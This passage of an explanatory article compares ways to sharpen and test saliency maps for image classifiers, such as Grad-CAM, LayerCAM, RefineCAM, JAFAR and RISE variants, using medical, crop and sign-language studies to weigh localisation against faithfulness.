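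Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may have relied on something outside the annotated areas. The networks learned to recognise pneumothorax to some extent, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.77 and 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If they used another sign that tends to accompany pneumothorax, the maps could be faithful and the networks untrustworthy, but if they used the pneumothorax itself, all the maps were wrong. Rank accuracy is the same in both cases, although a hospital would need to respond to them very differently.

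### Larger networks and better-placed maps

Larger networks often recognise objects more reliably, but their maps were not usually better placed when Cedro and Chlebus compared networks within each family, using five attribution methods including Grad-CAM. The largest network had the best-placed maps in 11 of 90 comparisons. In 48 there was no statistically significant difference, and in the other 31 a smaller network matched or beat the largest. Most of the differences were small.

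Grad-CAM was partly an exception. Its maps were best for the largest DenseNet on the COVID-19 images and the largest ResNet on the pets, but the smallest ResNet did better than the larger ones on COVID-19. Pretraining on other images didn't reliably help either. It improved the score in 15 of 60 comparisons, made it no better or worse in another 15, and made no significant difference in the rest. A hospital that replaces a network with a larger one therefore has to test the maps again.

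Training a network to produce better maps can move them closer to the outline, but this doesn't necessarily make them more faithful. Akter and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They then trained it again with the penalty that *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning* applies to inconsistent Grad-CAM maps. The training didn't use the tumour outlines.

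| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Mass accuracy | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (high is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (low is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Both localisation measures improved for all three types of tumour. Insertion also improved, but deletion got worse, and a third score, computed by removing whole regions instead of single pixels, stayed at 0.57. The changes in insertion and deletion are no larger than the usual variation between splits of the patients, so they may be due to chance. Akter and colleagues conclude that studies should report localisation and faithfulness separately.

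Earlier work found that a network can predict the type of tumour in these scans without using the tumour itself, from the surrounding anatomy and from which slice someone chose to represent the patient. The pituitary tumours may be an example. The ordinarily trained network identified 94.9% of them, but the brightest point of its map lay on the tumour in only 7.1% of cases. Pituitary tumours grow in a particular place at the base of the brain, so the network could identify them from the slice alone. If it did, a map that moved onto the tumour would look better to a radiologist but explain the network's prediction less accurately, unless the training had also changed what the network used.

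## Making the maps sharper and what that costs

In the chest X-rays that Cedro and Chlebus tested, the average pneumothorax outline is smaller than one cell of a 7 by 7 grid, so a Grad-CAM map on that grid could not trace it even if the network had relied on the pneumothorax alone. Researchers have proposed many ways to sharpen such maps. The added detail can make the explanation more precise if it comes from the network, for example from a layer with a finer grid. Detail taken from the photograph only makes the map look more precise, because the outline of a bird, for example, is sharp whether or not the network used it.

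### Shallower layers

The second stage of a ResNet has a 56 by 56 grid, with cells 4 pixels wide instead of 32. Grad-CAM does poorly there, partly because it has to reduce 3,136 gradients per feature map to one average. LayerCAM (2021) keeps a separate gradient for each cell and drops the negative ones:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big) A^k_{ij} \Big).$$

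Eshghi and colleagues say this change makes the fine detail of shallow layers usable. LayerCAM's formula differs from HiResCAM's only in the inner ReLU, but that can change the result. Suppose two filters respond with a value of 1 at the same cell, and their gradients are 3 and -5. HiResCAM adds the products of response and gradient, gets -2 and sets the cell to 0. LayerCAM drops the -5 and gives the cell a value of 3, so the map marks the cell as evidence for the class even though the negative contribution was larger.

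The detail in a LayerCAM map does come from the network. Shallow cells also have narrower receptive fields, so their colour is less likely to land beside the pixels that caused it. But shallow filters respond to edges and textures everywhere. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, traced Grad-CAM maps through the four stages of a small network that recognises 38 hand signs. The first-stage map followed every contour in the picture and highlighted the hand no more than the rest of the picture. The third-stage map had sharp peaks on individual fingers, and the last-stage map merged them into one patch.

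RefineCAM, a method by Domeniconi and colleagues, uses the deeper maps to clean up a shallow one. It upsamples the map from a chosen layer $l$ and the maps from all the deeper layers to the size of the image, then multiplies them pixel by pixel:

$$R^c_l = \prod_{l' \ge l} L^c_{l'}.$$

Suppose a photograph of a bird gives these values in four layers, from shallow to deep.

| Place | Values in the four layers | Product |
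|---|---|---|
| The bird's eye | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.65 |
| A blade of grass | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.003 |
| Plain breast feathers | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.06 |

The product removes the grass, as intended. It also nearly removes the feathers because the shallow filters detected no edges there, even though they scored as high as the eye in the deepest layer. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that RefineCAM can't restore a region that the original maps missed.

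The researchers scored RefineCAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ARCC, a measure they designed. ARCC combines the removal score ROAD with two other terms, one that is higher when the map marks less of the image and one that is higher when the map stays the same after being recomputed on the image masked by that map. RefineCAM raised LayerCAM's score from 0.52 to 0.55 on ResNet18 and from 0.58 to 0.64 on ConvNeXt-Tiny, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.27 on Swin-Tiny. These comparisons all start from the noisy map of the shallowest layer, so they don't show that RefineCAM is better than an ordinary map from the last layer.

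Some of the improvement also comes from how ARCC is calculated. Multiplying values between 0 and 1 usually shrinks the bright area, which counts toward a higher ARCC score. Domeniconi and colleagues also tried a version that takes a root of the product. The root doesn't change the order of the pixels, so the ROAD score must stay the same. But for Grad-CAM++ maps, ARCC was 0.57 with the root and 0.63 without it, a difference that can't come from a better choice of pixels.

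To check where the fine lines come from, a user can make RefineCAM maps for two classes that share a patch, such as two breeds of cat. If the lines are the same in both maps, they show what the shallow filters respond to rather than what supports either class. Guided Grad-CAM had this problem too.

### Shifted copies of the image

Morbidelli and colleagues keep the coarse grid but move the image. Shifting a photograph by part of a cell puts the object in a new position relative to the grid, so each shifted copy gives a slightly different measurement. Their method, Augmented Grad-CAM, makes 99 randomly rotated and shifted copies and computes a Grad-CAM map for each one and for the original. It then searches for one detailed map $h$ that would reproduce all 100 coarse maps:

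$$\min_h \; \frac{1}{2} \sum_{l=1}^{100} \| D\,T_l\,h - g_l \|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(h) + \frac{\mu}{2}\|h\|^2.$$

Here $g_l$ is the coarse map of copy $l$, $T_l$ applies that copy's rotation and shift, and $D$ shrinks the result to the coarse grid. $\mathrm{TV}(h)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the strength of the last two terms. The $\mathrm{TV}$ term favours flat areas separated by abrupt edges.

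The copies add information about the network because they record its responses at positions between the original cells. However, the formula treats a coarse map as a shrunken version of a detailed one and doesn't model the wide receptive fields or the averaged gradients, so errors from these can remain. The $\mathrm{TV}$ term can also produce sharp edges. If an edge moves when the user changes $\lambda$ or draws new copies, the measurements don't support its position.

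Morbidelli and colleagues tested the method by using VGG16 to draw boxes around objects. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs on which the class or the box was wrong.

| Map | Top guess | Best of five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| One Grad-CAM map | 59.1 | 49.7 |
| Average of the 100 maps | 59.6 | 50.3 |
| Maximum of the 100 maps | 58.2 | 48.6 |
| Augmented Grad-CAM | 57.3 | 47.5 |

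Taking the maximum at each pixel, without any reconstruction, gives about half of the improvement. A maximum can only enlarge the marked area, which helps a box cover the whole object, so some of the gain may not come from finer detail. Morbidelli and colleagues also could not reproduce the 56.5% error that Selvaraju and colleagues reported for ordinary Grad-CAM, which is lower than any figure Morbidelli and colleagues obtained.

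On the silicon wafer where the ordinary map for "scratch" had mostly marked a fingerprint, the augmented map was brightest on the scratch. This suggests that the original error depended on the wafer's orientation. Morbidelli and colleagues did not test either map by removing pixels, so their results are better evidence about location than about faithfulness. The method needs 100 forward and backward passes per image, plus the search for $h$.

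### Learned upsampling

Bilinear interpolation ignores the photograph. Couairon, Chambon and colleagues (2025), in *JAFAR*, trained a small network that uses the photograph as a guide when it enlarges the features of a vision transformer. It computes a list of numbers $q_p$ for each pixel $p$ from the colours and textures there. For each token $j$ it computes another list, $k_j$, from the image and the token's own features. It then turns their products into weights that add up to 1 for each pixel:

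$$a_{pj} = \frac{\exp(q_p \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_p \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the lists. The features at a pixel are the average of all the tokens' features with these weights.

JAFAR trains without labels. It receives a photograph and the features of a copy shrunk by a factor of 2 to 4, and learns to predict the features that the transformer computes from the original photograph. Each transformer needs its own trained upsampler.

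A short calculation shows what this does to a Grad-CAM map. Let $A^k_j$ be the value of feature map $k$ at token $j$, $\alpha_k$ the weight of that feature map, and $M_j = \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_j$ the coarse map before ReLU. The enlarged map at pixel $p$ is then

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \Big( \sum_j a_{pj} A^k_j \Big) = \sum_j a_{pj} M_j.$$

Every pixel of the sharp map is therefore a weighted average of the coarse map's values, of which ViT-B/16 has 196. Bilinear interpolation also takes a weighted average, but its weights are fixed. JAFAR's weights also depend on the photograph, which produces the crisp edges. These edges may be in the right place, since JAFAR has learned how the transformer's features usually follow the image, but they are a prediction, not a measurement of what the classifier used.

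A user can check this by shuffling the 196 values among the cells and applying the same weights again. If the bird's outline is still visible, it comes from the photograph.

### Comparing two classes

Some maps are too broad because the user asked too broad a question. A map for "tiger cat" marks the whole cat, since most of the evidence for a tiger cat is also evidence for other cats. *Finer-CAM* (2025) compares the target class with similar ones and lets the user set the strength of the comparison. With one similar class $d$ and a strength $\gamma$, the quantity to explain is

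$$S_c - \gamma S_d.$$

Grad-CAM's weights are averages of gradients, so the map before ReLU is $M_c - \gamma M_d$, where $M_c$ and $M_d$ are the maps for the two classes. For example, the cell over the cat's face might have a value of 5 for both "tiger cat" and a similar breed, while the cell over its flank has 4 for "tiger cat" and 1 for the other breed.

| Strength $\gamma$ | Face | Flank |
|---|---|---|
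| 0 (ordinary Grad-CAM) | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |

At full strength only the flank remains, perhaps because of its stripes. This information comes entirely from the network rather than from edges in the photograph, and it wasn't visible in the ordinary map. But the cells are no smaller, so the patch on the flank still can't show individual stripes. The map also depends on $\gamma$ and on the class chosen for comparison, so a caption should state both. To test the map, a user can cover the flank and see whether the difference between the two scores falls.

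In five images that Ahmed and Syfullah's sign-language network misclassified, the maps for the correct sign and the predicted sign fell on the same hand, so neither explained the mistake very well. Subtracting one map from the other would be a natural next step, but it might not be enough for the pair of signs that the network confused most often. Ahmed and Syfullah judge the difference between those two signs too fine for the 14 by 14 grid, and recommend a higher input or feature resolution.

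### Better masks and estimates for RISE

In RISE, the width of a mask cell sets both the size of the hidden areas and the amount of blur. Sakowicz separates the two by replacing the square cells with irregular polygons. The method scatters random points over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearest point, which divides the image into a Voronoi mesh. It then blurs the cell edges by a chosen amount. Using many meshes moves the boundaries from mask to mask, as the random shift does in ordinary RISE.

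Sakowicz's second change prevents masks that hide everything or show everything. The first adds nothing to the map, and the second adds the same amount to every pixel, so both waste a run. On a grid with $s$ cells a side and visibility $p$, such a mask occurs with probability

$$p^{s^2} + (1-p)^{s^2}.$$

This is about 4 in $10^{15}$ for the standard 7 by 7 grid with $p = 0.5$, so the change makes no difference there. On a 4 by 4 grid with $p = 0.1$, it is 18.5%.

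On ImageNet photographs, the two changes together improved deletion and insertion scores modestly but consistently, with larger gains for images containing several objects. Pointing game results improved only when the cells were large. The method still needs thousands of runs. Its random polygons don't follow the edges in the photograph, so any fine detail in the map reflects either the network's outputs or sampling noise. Repeating the whole process with new masks would show which of the two is responsible.

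A more efficient estimate could make finer grids affordable. One candidate is the total Sobol index, which measures how much of the variation in the output involves a given cell:

$$T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid \text{all cells except } i)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

In both of the earlier four-cell RISE examples, cells 1 and 2 have an index of 2/3 and the irrelevant cells have 0, so there is no background level to subtract. But variance has no sign, so a cell that lowers the score looks the same as one that raises it.

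The usual estimate draws $N$ random masks. For each mask, it makes one copy per cell and redraws only that cell in the copy. With $n$ cells, this takes $N(n+1)$ runs. For $N = 32$, that is 1,600 runs on a 7 by 7 grid and 6,304 on a 14 by 14 grid.

HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly the output depends on whether each cell is visible. It uses the same $N$ masks for all the cells, so it doesn't need a separate set of runs for each one. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HSIC as more efficient than averaging random masks. But smaller cells have weaker effects, which take more masks to detect. HSIC also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether revealing a cell raises or lowers the output.

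Gu and colleagues search for the important regions instead of sampling them at random. They divide a photograph into 64 superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. The standard greedy search adds the most useful patch at each step, so it compares 64 + 63 + ... + 1 = 2,080 candidates. It took about 4,080 runs per image, or roughly two per candidate.

The paper's own method, TRACE, looks for a small set of patches that work well together. It tries 32 random sets of eight patches, makes the patches in the seven best sets more likely to be drawn, and repeats this for five rounds, using at most 160 runs. The output is a mask with hard edges and no ranking of the patches. The network's outputs determine which patches are in the mask, but the edges follow colours in the photograph. Dividing the photograph into different patches should move the edges but leave the marked area roughly where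 it was.

A greedy search that starts from TRACE's patches can complete the ranking. For images that ResNet-101 classified correctly, this raised the insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848, but the deletion score worsened from 0.130 to 0.142. TRACE chooses patches by how well they produce the class on their own, so it makes sense that only insertion improved.

### When the sharper map is less faithful

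Grad-CAM++ (2018) changes how Grad-CAM computes the weight of each feature map. It keeps only the positive gradients and replaces the plain average with a weighted sum:

$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j} a^{kc}_{ij} \, \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big).$$

The coefficients $a^{kc}_{ij}$ come from higher derivatives of the score. The aim is to mark all the regions that support the class, even when there are several. The grid stays the same, so any difference in sharpness comes from how concentrated the map is.

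Ahmed and Syfullah compared Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 200 images of hand signs. The Grad-CAM++ maps were tight around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little of the background. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) makes the same comparison on 200 images of healthy and diseased crops. In the table, "confidence lost" is the average fall in the class probability when the image is multiplied by the map, which darkens everything the map doesn't mark.

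| Test | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, confidence lost | 53.7% | 97.4% | – |
| Signs, deletion (low is better) | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.211 |
| Signs, insertion (high is better) | 0.888 | 0.774 | 0.605 |
| Crops, confidence lost | 41.5% | 61.6% | – |
| Crops, deletion | 0.356 | 0.340 | 0.225 |
| Crops, insertion | 0.932 | 0.925 | 0.902 |

On the hand signs, the broader map did better in all three tests. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network uses evidence from the whole hand, so a map that covers only a few fingers leaves out much of that evidence.

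The gap between 97% and 54% is weak evidence, because the score for confidence lost favours larger maps, which keep more of the image. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that a map with the value 1 everywhere gets a perfect score because it hides nothing. They also built images in which only a small geometric shape determined the class, and found that this score agreed less with the shape's known location than any other score they tested.

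The deletion and insertion scores for the hand signs are better evidence, since they compare equal numbers of pixels at every step. They may still slightly favour the broader map. If a compact map is zero over most of the image, it doesn't rank the pixels there, so the score depends partly on an arbitrary order.

The crop study's results agree only in part. Grad-CAM scores slightly better on insertion, but Grad-CAM++ scores better on deletion, and removing pixels in random order worked better than following either map. Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and the signs of disease are spread across it, so removing a compact area leaves plenty of evidence. Random removal damages the texture everywhere. The study is also not independent confirmation, because it shares two authors with the sign-language study and uses a very similar network.

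A sharper map did better when Couairon and colleagues tested JAFAR. They made Grad-CAM maps for 2,000 photographs that ViT-B/16 had classified correctly, enlarged the maps with ten different methods, and kept only the pixels with positive values. The table shows six of the methods, all of them trained upsamplers except bilinear interpolation.

| Upsampling | Share of the image kept | Confidence lost |
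|---|---|---|
| LiFT | 9.4% | 66.9% |
| CARAFE | 34.9% | 49.9% |
| JAFAR | 44.1% | 17.4% |
| FeatUp | 58.2% | 15.3% |
| Bilinear | 59.9% | 19.0% |
| SAPA | 69.6% | 8.5% |

Size clearly matters, since confidence fell most with LiFT, which kept the least of the image, and least with SAPA, which kept the most. But size can't explain the result for JAFAR, which kept about a quarter less of the image than bilinear interpolation and still lost slightly less confidence.

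But this doesn't prove that JAFAR's edges show what the network used. Cutting along an object's outline removes distracting background and leaves a clean silhouette, which may be easy to classify. The network became more confident on 30.9% of the photographs cut with JAFAR, compared with 18.5% for bilinear interpolation. A segmentation program that finds outlines without using the classifier might do equally well, so it would make a good control.

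### Choosing a method

How sharp a map needs to be depends on the size of the detail that matters. If a developer only wants to know whether a classifier used the bird or the feeder beside it, a 7 by 7 map may be enough, and sharpening it would add sources of error. A dermatologist who needs to know which part of a mole's border affected the classification needs cells a few pixels wide. Enlarging the photograph before classifying it can make the map finer, but the network may not work well at an unfamiliar size. When Couairon and colleagues enlarged the input eight times, the resulting maps kept 38.0% of the image and lost 48.8% of the confidence.

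The next step is to find out why the existing map is too broad:

- If a HiResCAM map from the same layer looks different, averaging the gradients is part of the problem, and better upsampling won't fix it.
- If the two maps agree but the patch is only one or two cells wide, the grid is too coarse, and an earlier layer or shifted copies may help.
- If the maps for two similar classes look the same, subtracting one from the other is more useful than a finer grid.
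- If two RISE runs disagree, the map needs more masks or a different visibility before it needs smaller cells.

Sharpening can introduce errors that the original map didn't have, so the sharpened map needs its own tests. A randomisation test should scramble the classifier's weights but leave any trained upsampler unchanged. Any outline that remains can't come from what the classifier learned. Deletion and insertion tests should compare the sharp map with the coarse one and with a random pixel order, using the same fill for missing pixels in all three. If a test keeps only the marked region, it should keep the same number of pixels for both maps.

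The most direct check is to test the new detail by itself. Suppose the coarse map covers the whole mole and the sharpened one marks only its left border. The user can hide equal areas of the left and right borders in turn and compare how far the score falls. If both drops are equal, the sharpened map is wrong about the border, and the coarse one is better to show.
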